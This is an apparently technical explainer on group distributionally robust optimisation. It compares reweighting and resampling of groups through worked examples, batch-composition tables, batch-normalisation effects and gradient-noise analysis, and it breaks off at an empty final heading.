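# Resampling and Reweighting in Group Distributionally Robust Optimisation

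## The worst-group objective and two ways to pursue it

Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, trains machine-learning models to perform well on every part of their data. Ordinary training lowers the average error over all examples, and a model can reach a low average while failing on a small part of the data. Group DRO divides the training data into named groups and tries to lower the error of whichever group has the highest. In practice, it keeps a weight for each group and shifts weight during training towards groups with high error. The weights can multiply the error of each example (reweighting) or set how often training draws from each group (resampling). On average, both push the model in the same direction, but they differ in the computation they need, in noise and in which examples the model trains on.

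### Groups and their losses

A group can be a task, a data source or a combination of label and background. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019) built the Waterbirds image dataset by pasting photographs of birds onto new backgrounds, with 95% of the waterbirds over water and 95% of the landbirds over land. The two labels and two backgrounds make four groups. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land, so a model that uses only the background can classify almost all the training images correctly while getting nearly all of those 56 wrong. A network trained in the ordinary way classified 97.3% of test images correctly on average and 60.0% in its worst group.

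The loss on an example is a number that grows with the model's error. Ordinary training minimises the sum of p_g L_g(θ) over the k groups, where θ denotes the model's adjustable parameters, L_g(θ) is the average loss on group g, and p_g is the share of the dataset in group g.

This sum can be small even when one group's loss is large. In a dataset of 1,000 examples, for instance, 900 form group A and have target value 0, and 100 form group B and have target value 1, so p = (0.9, 0.1). The model predicts the same number θ for every example, and the loss is the squared error, so L_A = θ² and L_B = (1 − θ)². The average loss is lowest at θ = 0.1, where it equals 0.09, but the loss is 0.01 on A and 0.81 on B. At θ = 0.5, both groups have a loss of 0.25, so the average rises to 0.25.

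The best choice for someone who cares only about total error is θ = 0.1. One reason to move away from it is that p can change. *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026) gives a medical example in which the groups are patients who had different combinations of tests. Here p is how often doctors ordered each combination when the data were collected, and clinical practice changes. Even if p stays the same, a low average error doesn't guarantee a low error for patients in a rare group.

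### From a maximum to a game

Group DRO replaces the average with the largest group loss:

min over θ of max over g of L_g(θ)

In the small example the solution is θ = 0.5, since any other value lifts one of the two losses above 0.25.

A maximum over groups is awkward to optimise in small steps, because the identity of the worst group can change abruptly from one step to the next. An earlier group DRO algorithm did pick the worst group afresh at every step, and Sagawa and colleagues found it unstable in some settings. The usual way round this is to replace the choice of one group with a distribution q over all of them, using the identity

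max over g of L_g(θ) = max over q of Σ q_g L_g(θ)

where the q_g are non-negative and sum to 1. The proof is short. A weighted average can never exceed its largest term, so the right side is at most the left. Putting all the weight on the worst group reaches the left side exactly. At θ = 0.1, for instance, q = (0.5, 0.5) gives 0.41, and q = (0, 1) gives the full 0.81.

The identity also explains why the method is called distributionally robust. Each q describes a possible population in which group g makes up a share q_g of the examples. A model with a low worst-group loss has a low average loss in all of these populations, so it is robust to any change in the mixture of groups. This guarantee does not cover changes in the examples within a group. Sagawa and colleagues chose this limited robustness because guarding against every distribution near the training data can produce models tuned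 to implausible cases.

With q in place, the objective can be treated as a game in which a learner chooses θ to lower the weighted loss and an adversary chooses q to raise it. The adversary is only a rule for updating the k numbers in q, but treating it as a player lets researchers use the theory of repeated games, as Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2023) do in *Stochastic Approximation Approaches to Group Distributionally Robust Optimization and Beyond*. They point out the complication that both players have only estimates of the true group losses, based on a few sampled examples.

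The small example has an exact equilibrium. If the adversary puts weight b on group B, the learner's best reply is θ = b, which gives a weighted loss of b(1 − b). The adversary maximises this loss at b = 0.5, where it equals 0.25, which is also the lowest worst-group loss the learner can achieve. The equilibrium q is spread over both groups, although the most damaging q against any fixed θ can always put all its weight on one group. An adversary that switched to the worst group each time would push θ back and forth, towards 1 and then towards 0, so practical algorithms change q gradually.

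### The 2019 algorithm, line by line

Most later work starts from the online algorithm of Sagawa and colleagues, which builds on stochastic gradient descent. Stochastic gradient descent uses a few randomly drawn examples to estimate the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and moves θ a small step the opposite way. The examples used for one step form a mini-batch, or batch for short. The published algorithm uses one example per step. It starts with initial values of θ and q, usually with q equal on all groups, and then repeats the following.

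1. Draw a group g uniformly, so that each of the k groups has probability 1/k whatever its size.
2. Draw one example from that group and compute its loss ℓ.
3. Multiply q_g by exp(η_q ℓ), where η_q is a step size for the adversary. The other entries of q stay as they are.
4. Divide every entry of q by their sum, so that q is again a distribution.
5. Move θ against the gradient of ℓ, by a step of length η_θ q_g times the gradient, where η_θ is the learning rate.

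In steps 3 and 4, the adversary updates the group weights. Because the factors multiply over time, the ratio between two groups' weights depends on the difference between their total losses seen so far. A group whose loss stays slightly higher than the others' will eventually receive most of the weight, while a single example with an unusually high loss has a limited effect if η_q is small.

The small example starts at θ = 0.1 and q = (0.5, 0.5), with η_θ = 0.1 and η_q = 1, which is far too large in practice but makes the updates easy to follow. If the draw falls on group B, the loss is 0.81 and q_B grows from 0.5 to about 0.69. The gradient is −1.8, so θ rises by 0.1 × 0.69 × 1.8 ≈ 0.12, to about 0.22. If the draw falls on A instead, the loss is only 0.01, so q hardly changes, and θ falls to 0.09. Both groups come up equally often, but a draw from B moves θ much further.

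This is reweighting: q never touches the draw in step 1, and enters only as a multiplier in step 5. To state this in general takes one more distribution. Let s be the distribution from which training actually draws groups. Then p describes the dataset, q describes what the adversary wants the model to work on, and s describes what arrives in the batch. Reweighting holds s fixed and multiplies the loss of each example from group g by q_g/s_g. The average step is then right whatever s is, provided that s gives every group some chance:

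Σ s_g × (q_g/s_g) × ∇L_g = Σ q_g ∇L_g

where ∇ stands for the gradient with respect to θ. In the 2019 algorithm s_g = 1/k, so the exact multiplier is k q_g. The published step has q_g alone, and a learning rate k times larger makes up the difference. Zhang and colleagues write the factor out when they restate the algorithm.

Uniform sampling is one of several choices of s. Cairney-Leeming, Sanyal and Lampert (2026), in *Adaptive Sampling and Clipping for Private Worst-Case Group Optimization*, describe a version that samples each batch uniformly from the whole dataset, so that s equals p, and weights each example by q_g/p_g. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) also applies reweighting to language models, scaling each prompt's contribution to the update without changing how prompts are sampled.

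### Letting q fill the batch

Another easy solution to the identity above is s = q, which makes every multiplier 1. Groups are then sampled from the adversary's distribution, all examples count the same, and the average step is still Σ q_g ∇L_g. This is resampling, and an adversary that works this way is an adversarial sampler.

Suppose that in the small example q has reached (0.3, 0.7). Reweighting with s = p draws nine examples of A for each one of B and multiplies their losses by 0.33 and 7, respectively. Reweighting with uniform draws samples both groups equally and multiplies their losses by 0.6 and 1.4. Resampling draws three examples of A for every seven of B and leaves their losses unchanged. In each case group B supplies 70% of the total weight.

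Implementations of resampling differ slightly. An algorithm by Zhang and colleagues draws a single group from q at each step and leaves its gradient unweighted. Cairney-Leeming and colleagues, who need to add noise to protect personal data, give group g a fraction q_g of the batch, rounded to whole examples. *AutoMixAlign* (Corrado, Katz-Samuels and colleagues, 2025) offers both reweighting and resampling for the same language-model objective, with tasks as the groups. Its reweighting version follows the 2019 algorithm and samples tasks uniformly. Its resampling version draws tasks from a blend of q and the uniform distribution, s_g = (1 − c) q_g + c/k with c between 0 and 1, so that no task disappears from training. The average step then follows s rather than q, a small difference when c is small.

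Resampling complicates the adversary's update. *Aligning Distributionally Robust Optimization with Practical Deep Learning Needs* (2025) works out the scaling factors for several ways of drawing groups. When groups are drawn uniformly, q_g multiplies the learner's gradient. When they are drawn from q, that factor drops out, but the adversary must divide each observed loss by q_g because groups with small q_g are rarely drawn. The same correction is central to EXP3, the learning rule that Corrado and colleagues use for their sampler.

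### Fixed and adaptive q

In group DRO, q is adaptive because the adversary recomputes it from the losses during training. A simpler approach is to fix a target distribution before training, most often with equal weight for every group, or for every class (label) when the groups aren't recorded. *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (2022) places both approaches in one family of methods that give each example a weight at each step. The weights stay constant in fixed importance weighting and change in group DRO.

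Much of the evidence on resampling and reweighting concerns fixed targets. An, Ying and Zhu (2020), in *Why resampling outperforms reweighting for correcting sampling bias with stochastic gradients*, compare the two methods when the population's true proportions are known and the sample's proportions differ from them. Youbi Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, compare fixed balancing of classes and groups with group DRO. LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, compare several kinds of class balancing, and *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) makes the same comparison for groups.

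These papers do not agree on terminology, as LaBonte and colleagues note, and a reader who misses this can take a result to mean its opposite.

| Source | Its term | Procedure | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Youbi Idrissi and colleagues | Reweighting | Change each example's chance of entering a batch | Fixed resampling |
| Sagawa and colleagues | Upweighting | Draw every group with equal probability | Fixed resampling |
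| LaBonte and colleagues | Upsampling | Draw every class with equal probability | Fixed resampling |
| LaBonte and colleagues | Subsetting | Delete data from the larger classes once, before training | Fixed resampling, with less data |
| LaBonte and colleagues | Upweighting | Multiply the loss on smaller classes | Fixed reweighting |

In the small example, a fixed q could replace the adversary because the two groups are symmetric: equal weights lead straight to θ = 0.5. If we multiply the loss on B by four, so that L_B = 4(1 − θ)², equal weights instead lead to θ = 0.8, with a loss of 0.16 on B and 0.64 on A, and the large group is now the worse off. The worst-group solution is θ = 2/3, where both losses are about 0.44, and the weights that produce it are 2/3 on A and 1/3 on B. We can't work out these weights from the group sizes alone. Something similar may have happened on MultiNLI, a dataset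 of sentence pairs, where drawing equally from each group gave a worst-group accuracy of 64.8%, against 77.7% for group DRO.

*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* shows that if the loss is convex (bowl-shaped) in θ, and some technical conditions hold, there is a fixed weighting for which the worst-group solution also minimises the weighted average loss. Finding that weighting, however, amounts to solving the group DRO problem. The result does not hold for non-convex losses, such as those of neural networks. The paper gives an example with two data points in which the best θ has a worst-case loss of 0.6, while the minimiser under any fixed weights has a worst-case loss of 1.0. This is a strong argument against trusting fixed weights in general, but a weaker one in practice, because Youbi Idrissi and colleagues found that simple group balancing came close to group DRO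 on most of their benchmarks.

Results for fixed targets only partly carry over to group DRO. At any single step, the adversary's q is a fixed set of numbers, so calculations of the gradient's average or spread for a fixed target still hold. Over many steps, the two cases differ because sampling affects q but not a fixed target. An adversarial sampler updates q using only the groups it draws, and the updated q determines which groups it draws next.

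## What each method puts in a batch and what it costs

Reweighting and resampling give the same average update, but they differ in how many examples of each group the computer processes and how much each example counts.

### One average step, many ways to draw

The multiplier q_g/s_g cancels the probability s_g of drawing group g, so the average step is Σ q_g ∇L_g. This holds for any s that gives every group with weight in q some chance of being drawn, because no multiplier can make up for a group that training never draws. Averaging several such draws in a batch does not change the expected gradient.

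Needell, Srebro and Ward (2013), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent, Weighted Sampling, and the Randomized Kaczmarz algorithm*, give the same identity for individual examples. The objective and its minimiser do not depend on s, and the usual guarantees for stochastic gradient descent still apply, though with different constants. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* relies on this identity when it weights gradients instead of redrawing prompts. But the identity holds only on average. An and colleagues also call resampling and reweighting statistically equivalent, but explain why the two can behave differently with stochastic gradients.

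Mixtures of the two methods are equally valid. With the blended sampler of Corrado and colleagues, s_g = (1 − c) q_g + c/k, multiplying each loss by the leftover weight q_g/s_g would make the average step follow q exactly. With q = (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) and c = 0.2, the draws follow (0.61, 0.13, 0.13, 0.13), and the leftover weights are about 1.15 for the first group and 0.77 for the others. No leftover weight can exceed 1/(1 − c), here 1.25, because s_g is at least (1 − c) q_g. Needell and colleagues use the same technique under the name partially biased sampling. They take half their draws from the target distribution, which keeps every weight at or below 2.

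*Machine and Deep Learning for Credit Scoring* (2024) gives the leftover weight for a lender whose data contain few defaulters as the target proportion divided by the drawn proportion. If defaulters should count for 50% of the loss and make up 30% of the draws, each defaulter gets a weight of 0.5/0.3 ≈ 1.67 and each good borrower 0.5/0.7 ≈ 0.71. The paper also warns that a model trained this way no longer predicts real default probabilities, since it has learned from a population with a different share of defaulters. This applies however the rebalancing is split between draws and weights.

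### The right scale for each player

The adversary also needs an unbiased estimate of each group's loss. If it observes loss ℓ on an example from group g, it can record ℓ/s_g for that group and zero for all the others. Group g is drawn with probability s_g, so the expected value recorded for it is L_g. The learner's multiplier is therefore q_g/s_g and the adversary's is 1/s_g, whatever the sampling scheme.

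*Aligning Distributionally Robust Optimization with Practical Deep Learning Needs* works through three schemes for its algorithm, ALSO (Adaptive Loss Scaling Optimizer), in an appendix. Its constants differ from those required for group DRO. The table gives both sets of constants for a single drawn example, in the notation used so far.

| How training draws an example | s_g | Learner's multiplier for group DRO | Adversary's estimate for group DRO | Learner's multiplier in ALSO | Adversary's estimate in ALSO |
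|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniformly from the whole dataset | p_g | q_g/p_g | ℓ/p_g | k q_g | k ℓ |
| Uniformly over groups, then within the group | 1/k | k q_g | k ℓ | k² p_g q_g | k² p_g ℓ |
| Group from q, then within the group | q_g | 1 | ℓ/q_g | k p_g | k p_g ℓ/q_g |

Every ALSO entry is the group DRO entry times k p_g, because the ALSO objective adds up the losses in a group and multiplies the sum by k/n, where n is the number of examples in the dataset. The group's term is then k p_g L_g instead of L_g. The constant k/n is there so that a uniform q reproduces ordinary training exactly. Because ALSO sums the losses, the adversary responds to a group's total loss, and a small group needs a much higher average loss to attract weight. On Waterbirds, the 56 waterbirds on land would need an average loss about 21 times that of a group holding a quarter of the data.

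In the small example with p = (0.9, 0.1), the two terms become 1.8θ² and 0.2(1 − θ)². Without ALSO's regularisation, the larger term is smallest at θ = 0.25, where the loss on B is 0.56. Group DRO reaches a loss of 0.25 on both groups. The group DRO columns are therefore the ones to use for the worst-group objective, unless all groups are the same size, in which case k p_g = 1 and the columns agree. They agree in the experiment where ALSO does draw from q, because its groups are different distortions or attacks applied to the same images and so are equal in size.

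The appendix's constants are correct for ALSO's own objective. Two misprints in the derivations, a gradient in place of a loss and the learner's symbol in place of the adversary's, do not affect them. The main algorithm has a more serious sign error. The printed update of q subtracts the loss estimate, which would move weight away from high-loss groups, so an implementation has to add the estimate instead.

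### Counting q twice

It is easy to make the mistake of sampling groups from q and also multiplying each loss by q_g. Group g then appears with probability q_g and is weighted by q_g each time, so its share of the update is proportional to q_g². If q = (0.8, 0.2), the squares are 0.64 and 0.04, which normalise to effective weights of roughly (0.94, 0.06). The squares sum to 0.68 rather than 1, so the step is also shorter than intended.

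In group DRO, counting q twice can be hard to notice because the adversary can partly make up for it. If q starts uniform, each q_g is proportional to exp(η_q × the group's total loss so far), so squaring it has the same effect as doubling η_q. When the loss on B in the small example is four times larger, the two losses are equal if the model trains on (2/3, 1/3). An algorithm that counts q twice trains on that mixture when q is about (0.59, 0.41). It could still settle on the right θ, but its recorded q would differ from the training mixture, and the doubled step size makes it more likely to oscillate. With a fixed target, nothing corrects the error, so the model trains on the wrong mixture.

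Ren, Yu and colleagues (2020) report a related problem with fixed class sizes in *Balanced Meta-Softmax for Long-Tailed Visual Recognition*. Their loss function already corrects for the number of training images n_j in each class j by multiplying the class's exponentiated score by n_j before turning scores into probabilities. They found that adding a common sampler that draws all classes equally could make results worse. As the training loss approaches zero, the effective weight on class j becomes proportional to 1/n_j² instead of 1/n_j. A class of 10 images should get 100 times the weight per image of a class of 1,000, but it gets 10,000 times. Ren and colleagues call this over-balance. Sampling does not move the global minimum of their loss, but they suspect that the excess weight leads training into local minima that favour the small classes. They therefore learn the sampling rates, using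 a class-balanced set drawn from the training data to evaluate them.

One can catch most errors of this kind by multiplying each group's probability of being drawn by the weight on its loss, then checking that the normalised products equal q.

### A batch of 32

The table shows the average make-up of a batch of 32 under resampling and two versions of reweighting, for four groups with q = (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1). The second version of reweighting draws from the whole dataset, where we assume group 1 is rare, with p = (0.04, 0.32, 0.32, 0.32).

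| Method | Examples of group 1 | Weight of each | Examples of each other group | Weight of each | Computation spent on groups 2 to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting, equal draws | 8 | 2.8 | 8 | 0.4 | 75% |
| Reweighting, draws from p | 1.28 | 17.5 | 10.24 | 0.31 | 96% |
| Resampling | 22.4 | 1 | 3.2 | 1 | 30% |

In all three rows, group 1 supplies 22.4 of the 32 units of weight and each other group supplies 3.2. Computing a gradient takes the same amount of computation whatever its weight, assuming examples of similar length. With equal draws, three quarters of the computation therefore goes to the other three groups, which supply 30% of the weight. Equal draws would need a batch of about 90 to process as many group 1 examples as resampling does.

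A weight of 0.4 is not negligible, but the waste grows as q becomes more concentrated. At q = (0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01), the same 24 examples from groups 2 to 4 have a weight of 0.04 each and supply 3% of the total weight. If q is uniform, equal draws and resampling are the same method and nothing is wasted.

To argue for resampling, Corrado and colleagues consider the extreme case in which one task has all the weight. Reweighting still takes b/k examples from each task, where b is the batch size and k is the number of tasks, but only one task's examples contribute to the gradient. With 32 examples and four tasks, 24 examples contribute nothing. With 11 tasks, as in the comparison they built to measure the effect, the unused share would be ten elevenths of the batch.

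The argument holds for the gradient, but neither of their algorithms can reach that extreme, because both mix q with the uniform distribution. Short of the extreme, low-weight examples are still useful because the adversary uses their losses to detect whether a neglected task has become worse. These losses require only a forward pass. Only the learner needs the backward pass, which computes the gradient. An implementation could therefore save some computation by skipping the backward pass for groups with almost no weight, though this would introduce a small bias.

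The adversary's computation barely affects the comparison. The ALSO paper timed the parts of a training step for ResNet-18, an image network, with a batch of 64 and up to a million separate weights in q. Updating q took less time than updating the model's parameters, and both took much less time than computing gradients. Most group DRO problems have far fewer than a million groups.

### What reweighting gets for its cost

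Reweighting with a stratified batch, which has a fixed number of examples from each group, gives the adversary a fresh loss for every group at every step. Resampling does not, because a batch can miss a group entirely. In the batch above, each of the three small groups has a 0.9³² ≈ 3% chance of being absent, and about one batch in ten lacks at least one of them. Corrado and colleagues' plot of the excess loss on a coding dataset has gaps because the sampler drew no coding examples at some updates.

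Reweighting loses much of this advantage if it draws from p. Group 1 would then be missing from 27% of batches, even though it has 70% of the weight. *Rethinking Loss Reweighting for Imbalance Learning as an Inverse Problem* (2026) describes the same difficulty for rare classes. Its method computes weights from the classes in each batch. Rare classes appear only sporadically, so they have too little influence over training as a whole, and the method adds a second, longer-term weighting to compensate.

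The multiplier q_g/s_g already compensates for a group's absence from some batches by giving a rarely drawn group a larger weight when it does appear. The group's average influence is correct, but it comes in occasional large steps. Some implementations, including the reweighting algorithm of Corrado and colleagues, instead average each group's losses within the batch and multiply that average by q_g. A missing group then contributes nothing, and no later step makes up for it. This doesn't affect the balance between groups under uniform draws, where all groups are equally likely to be missing, but under draws from p, group 1 would receive only 73% of its intended weight.

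Reweighting can also work with an unmodified data loader. ALSO's main version draws uniformly from all examples so that it fits into standard training code. Resampling needs a loader that can fetch an example from any group on demand and sample according to q as it changes. This is easy when the groups are separate datasets, or when the program can draw an image first and choose the group afterwards, as with ALSO's image distortions. It is harder when the data arrive as a stream in proportions p.

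For streams, Needell and colleagues discuss rejection sampling, which accepts each arriving example with a probability proportional to its weight and discards the rest. In the small example, p = (0.9, 0.1) and q = (0.3, 0.7), so q_g/p_g is 1/3 for A and 7 for B. The program keeps every example of B and one in 21 of A, so on average it reads seven examples for each one it uses. This is worthwhile if reading an example takes much less time than computing its gradient, but it brings no gain if obtaining the data takes most of the resources.

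Another advantage of a fixed s is that the proportions in the batch stay the same while q changes. This matters for any part of the model that depends on the whole batch.

### Statistics computed over the batch

Batch normalisation, a standard component of image networks, is the main example. It takes a feature x inside the network and replaces it with

(x − μ)/√(σ² + ε)

where μ and σ² are the mean and variance of that feature over the batch and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. As Wu and Johnson (2021), in *Rethinking "Batch" in BatchNorm*, stress, the output for one example therefore depends on which other examples share its batch.

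Loss weights are applied after the network produces its outputs, so they don't affect μ and σ². Every example in the batch counts equally in these statistics, which therefore depend on s. Suppose a feature equals 0 on every example of group 1 and 1 on all others. With equal draws from the four groups, its mean is 0.75 and its standard deviation is 0.43, so group 1's value is normalised to −1.73. If the batch instead follows q = (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1), the mean is 0.30 and the standard deviation is 0.46, so the value becomes −0.65, and the next layer receives a different input for the same image and the same θ.

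The identity at the start of the section assumes that an example's gradient depends only on the example and θ. With batch normalisation, the gradient also depends on s, so reweighting and resampling no longer have exactly the same average step.

*Consistent Batch Normalization for Weighted Loss in Imbalanced-Data Environment* (2020) treats the mismatch as a defect of weighted losses and proposes weighting the batch mean and variance in the same way as the loss. In the example, this gives a mean of 0.30 under equal draws, as q requires. *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (2018) provides indirect evidence that loss weights and batch normalisation interact. In its experiments, weighting had some effect on residual networks, a common type of image network, but the effect disappeared without batch normalisation. The paper only speculates about the mechanism, which may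 have more to do with the size of the network's parameters than with the mixture in the batch.

At test time there is usually no batch to average over, so the network uses stored statistics, most often a running average from training. Wu and Johnson found that this average lags behind the current model, especially early in training. After 30 epochs of one run with very large batches, an image classifier's validation error was 52.8% with the running average and about 39.4% with statistics recomputed from the current model. The gap had almost closed by the end of training. Resampling adds another source of lag, because the running average also mixes batches drawn from older versions of q.

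A network's error can depend heavily on which data its stored statistics are computed from. Wu and Johnson recomputed only these statistics in one trained network. On images with altered contrast, statistics from similarly altered images cut the error from 40.8% to 33.1%. On ordinary images, those same statistics raised the error from 23.4% to 39.7%.

Some resampling algorithms produce batches that contain a single group. Training then normalises each group by its own statistics, while testing uses one set for all groups, and this mismatch can reduce accuracy. Wu and Johnson tested the equivalent mismatch in an object detector whose shared layers receive five kinds of input. Average precision, a standard accuracy score for detectors, was 34.1 with separate statistics in training and shared ones in testing, compared with 39.1 when training and testing both used shared statistics or both used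 separate ones. A mixed batch can have the same problem if it is split across several processors, because standard implementations normalise the examples on each processor separately. If the loader sorts examples by group, each processor may receive only one group.

The simplest precaution is to hold the model fixed and recompute the statistics before evaluation, using examples from a deliberately chosen mixture. Between 1,000 and 10,000 images were enough in Wu and Johnson's tests, and they estimate that doing this once per epoch on ImageNet, a dataset of over a million images, adds about 0.5% to the computation needed for training. It is less clear which mixture to choose, and they advise testing this case by case. Methods that normalise each example separately don't require this choice. Most language models use one of these methods, so the choice of s doesn't change how each example is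 normalised.

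## Gradient noise and the choice of learning rate

Reweighting and resampling take the same step on average, but individual steps can vary more under one method than the other. This variation, called gradient noise, limits how large the learning rate can be and how fast training progresses.

### The noise in one draw

Suppose training draws group g with probability s_g, draws one example from it and multiplies the gradient by q_g/s_g. Let m_g be the mean squared length (norm) of the gradient over examples in group g. The estimate's second moment, meaning its average squared length, is then

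Σ s_g × (q_g/s_g)² × m_g = Σ (q_g²/s_g) m_g

The variance of a step is its second moment minus the squared length of the average step. The average step is the same for every sampling scheme s, so we can compare the schemes' variances using their second moments alone.

For resampling, s = q and the sum becomes Σ q_g m_g. With p = (0.9, 0.1), q = (0.4, 0.6) and equal m_g, reweighting from p gives 0.16/0.9 + 0.36/0.1 ≈ 3.78 times the value for resampling. Almost all of this comes from group 2, which is drawn one time in ten and has a multiplier of 6. Reweighting with uniform draws gives only 1.04 times the resampling value, because the uniform distribution is close to this q. The increase therefore comes from the difference between s and q, and it is much smaller for the 2019 group DRO algorithm, which draws groups uniformly, than for reweighting from p.

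*Constant Step Size Least-Mean-Square* (2014) states that class weights make the gradients of a rare class very large, while sampling the class more often leaves them unchanged. *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model* (2021) uses a similar variance argument to explain why oversampling is more stable than weighting in practice.

Li, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Upsample or Upweight?*, compared the gradient noise of reweighting and resampling in machine translation. They trained on 56 million English–Czech sentence pairs and 600,000 English–Romanian pairs, with target shares proportional to dataset size raised to the power 1/τ, so a larger τ gives Romanian a larger share. If m_g is equal for both languages, the formula predicts that reweighting has 1.7, 3.8 and 8.3 times the second moment of resampling at τ = 2, 3 and 5. The measured variance of the gradient norm between batches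 was 2.25 for reweighting and 0.62 for resampling. Reweighting had the higher variance, as predicted, but the variance of a norm ignores changes in the gradient's direction, so it isn't quite the quantity in the formula.

### When reweighting is the less noisy method

Li and colleagues also state a theorem that reweighting never has the lower variance, but their proof assumes that the squared gradient is equal in all domains, and the theorem fails without that assumption. In the example, the second moment is 0.178 m_1 + 3.6 m_2 for reweighting from p and 0.4 m_1 + 0.6 m_2 for resampling. Reweighting therefore has the lower variance once m_1 exceeds 13.5 m_2, which happens when gradients in group 1 are more than about 3.7 times as long as those in group 2. With two groups, this threshold is always the ratio of the two multipliers, here 6/0.444.

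The second moment is smallest when s is proportional to q_g √m_g. *Exploring Variance Reduction in Importance Sampling for Efficient DNN Training* (2025) gives the same rule for single examples under a uniform target, where each example is drawn with probability proportional to its gradient norm. At the threshold of 13.5, the best s is about (0.71, 0.29), which gives a second moment of 4.3 m_2, compared with 6.0 m_2 under either method.

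This s is also proportional to √(p_g q_g), the geometric mean of the two methods' sampling probabilities. It is a cautious choice when the m_g are unknown, because with equal m_g its gradient noise is 1.47 times that of resampling, compared with 3.78 times for reweighting. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) tries a similar split in reinforcement learning, putting half of the correction for hard prompts into the draws and half into the weights. The average reward per prompt was similar to that of pure sampling, which drew hard prompts too often.

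The exception is probably uncommon in group DRO. In the small example, which uses squared error, the squared gradient is exactly four times the loss. The group that the adversary upweights therefore also has larger gradients, and resampling gains more than in the equal-m_g calculation. The opposite can happen when the adversary uses excess loss, which is the model's loss minus that of a reference model. A task full of unpredictable text may have large gradients on individual examples but almost no excess loss.

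Estimating m_g takes extra work. *Variance-Aware Adaptive Weighting for Diffusion Model Training* (2026) rejects the variance-optimal sampler because estimating it during training takes too much computation. It changes the loss weights instead, which also changes the objective. *Binary Discrete Diffusion* (2026) uses an estimate that takes less computation. It divides the range of noise levels into 32 bins and keeps a running average of squared gradients in each, taken with respect to the network's outputs instead of its parameters. Training then draws more often from bins with large gradients and adjusts the loss weights to compensate. This improved on the basic sampling schedule in all of the paper's experiments. The same method would work with groups in place of bins, with each estimate multiplied by q_g.

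### Fixed counts and random counts

With a batch, we can also choose whether the number of examples from each group is random or fixed. We can write m_g as v_g + |∇L_g|², where v_g is the variance of gradients within group g and ∇L_g is the group's average gradient. Let D be the average squared distance, weighted by q, between the groups' average gradients and the overall step. The variances for a batch of b examples are as follows.

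| Batch | Variance multiplied by b | With q = (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) and every v_g = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Resampling, random counts | Σ q_g v_g + D | 1 + D |
| Resampling, stratified | Σ q_g v_g | 1 |
| Reweighting, equal counts | k Σ q_g² v_g | 2.08 |

Equal-count reweighting therefore has 2.08 times the within-group variance of stratified resampling, and would need a batch of about 67 to match a stratified resampled batch of 32. It is still less noisy than random resampling if the groups' gradients differ enough that D is above 1.08. When q is near uniform, the variance ratio is close to 1 and equal-count reweighting has no D term. At q = (0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01) the ratio is 3.76, while D is usually small because nearly every draw comes from the same group, so random resampling is less noisy.

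D need not shrink as training converges. At the solution of the small example, θ = 0.5, the gradients are 1 on group A and −1 on group B, and they cancel when q = (0.5, 0.5). A stratified batch gives a gradient of exactly zero because all examples in a group are identical. The gradient from a randomly resampled batch of 32 has a root-mean-square deviation from zero of about 0.18, so θ keeps fluctuating around the solution.

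Stratified resampling removes this noise with almost no overhead. The counts it requires, such as the 22.4 and 3.2 in the earlier batch of 32, are rarely whole numbers. Rounding them the same way every time would shift the mixture slightly, but rounding up at random, with probability equal to the fractional part, keeps the average correct. If the groups differ in v_g, the best counts are proportional to q_g √v_g.

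### The two-minimum example

The effect of this noise depends on the learning rate. An and colleagues illustrate this with a model that has one parameter, θ, and two groups. Group 1 has the loss ½(θ + 1)² − ½ when θ ≤ 0 and zero otherwise. Group 2 has the loss ½(θ − 1)² − ½ when θ > 0 and zero otherwise. With q = (0.4, 0.6), the weighted loss has minima of −0.2 at θ = −1 and −0.3 at θ = 1, so θ = 1 is the desired solution. The group proportions in the data are p = (0.9, 0.1).

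Near θ = 1, only group 2 has a nonzero gradient, which is θ − 1. Under resampling, a step with learning rate η multiplies θ − 1 by 1 − η with probability 0.6 and leaves it unchanged otherwise. Under reweighting, a step multiplies it by 1 − 6η with probability 0.1 and leaves it unchanged otherwise. The average factor is 1 − 0.6η for both methods.

An and colleagues call a minimum stochastically stable if the average squared distance from it does not grow. Their first lemma gives the conditions for resampling and their second those for reweighting:

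| Method | Stable at θ = −1 if | Stable at θ = 1 if |
|---|---|---|
| Resampling | (1 − ηq_1)² + η²q_1q_2 ≤ 1 | (1 − ηq_2)² + η²q_1q_2 ≤ 1 |
| Reweighting | (1 − ηq_1)² + η²p_1p_2(q_1/p_1)² ≤ 1 | (1 − ηq_2)² + η²p_1p_2(q_2/p_2)² ≤ 1 |

The first term in each condition comes from the average step and the second from the noise. For resampling, both conditions simplify to η ≤ 2. For reweighting, they become η ≤ 2p_1/q_1 = 4.5 at the wrong minimum and η ≤ 2p_2/q_2 = 1/3 at the desired one. In every case the limit is 2 divided by the multiplier of the group that matters at that minimum. Reweighting with uniform draws has a multiplier of 1.2 at θ = 1, so its limit there is about 1.67, close to resampling's limit of 2.

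This explains An and colleagues' simulation at η = 0.5, where the reweighted run starts at θ = 1.1 and ends at −1. Each draw from group 2 multiplies the signed distance from 1 by 1 − 3 = −2, so successive draws move θ to 0.8, 1.4, 0.2, 2.6 and then −2.2, where group 2 has zero gradient and cannot pull it back. The resampled run starts further from 1, at θ = 2, but stays close to 1. In their sweep over learning rates, resampling was more stable unless η was below about 0.4, which is close to the boundary in the lemma.

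A smaller learning rate removes the instability, but even at its best learning rate, reweighting converges more slowly than resampling because only one draw in ten comes from the relevant group. The average squared distance falls fastest at η = 1 for resampling, which leaves 40% of it after each step, and at η = 1/6 for reweighting, which leaves 90%. Cutting it to a hundredth takes about 5 steps with resampling and 44 with reweighting.

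### Small steps and the stationary distribution

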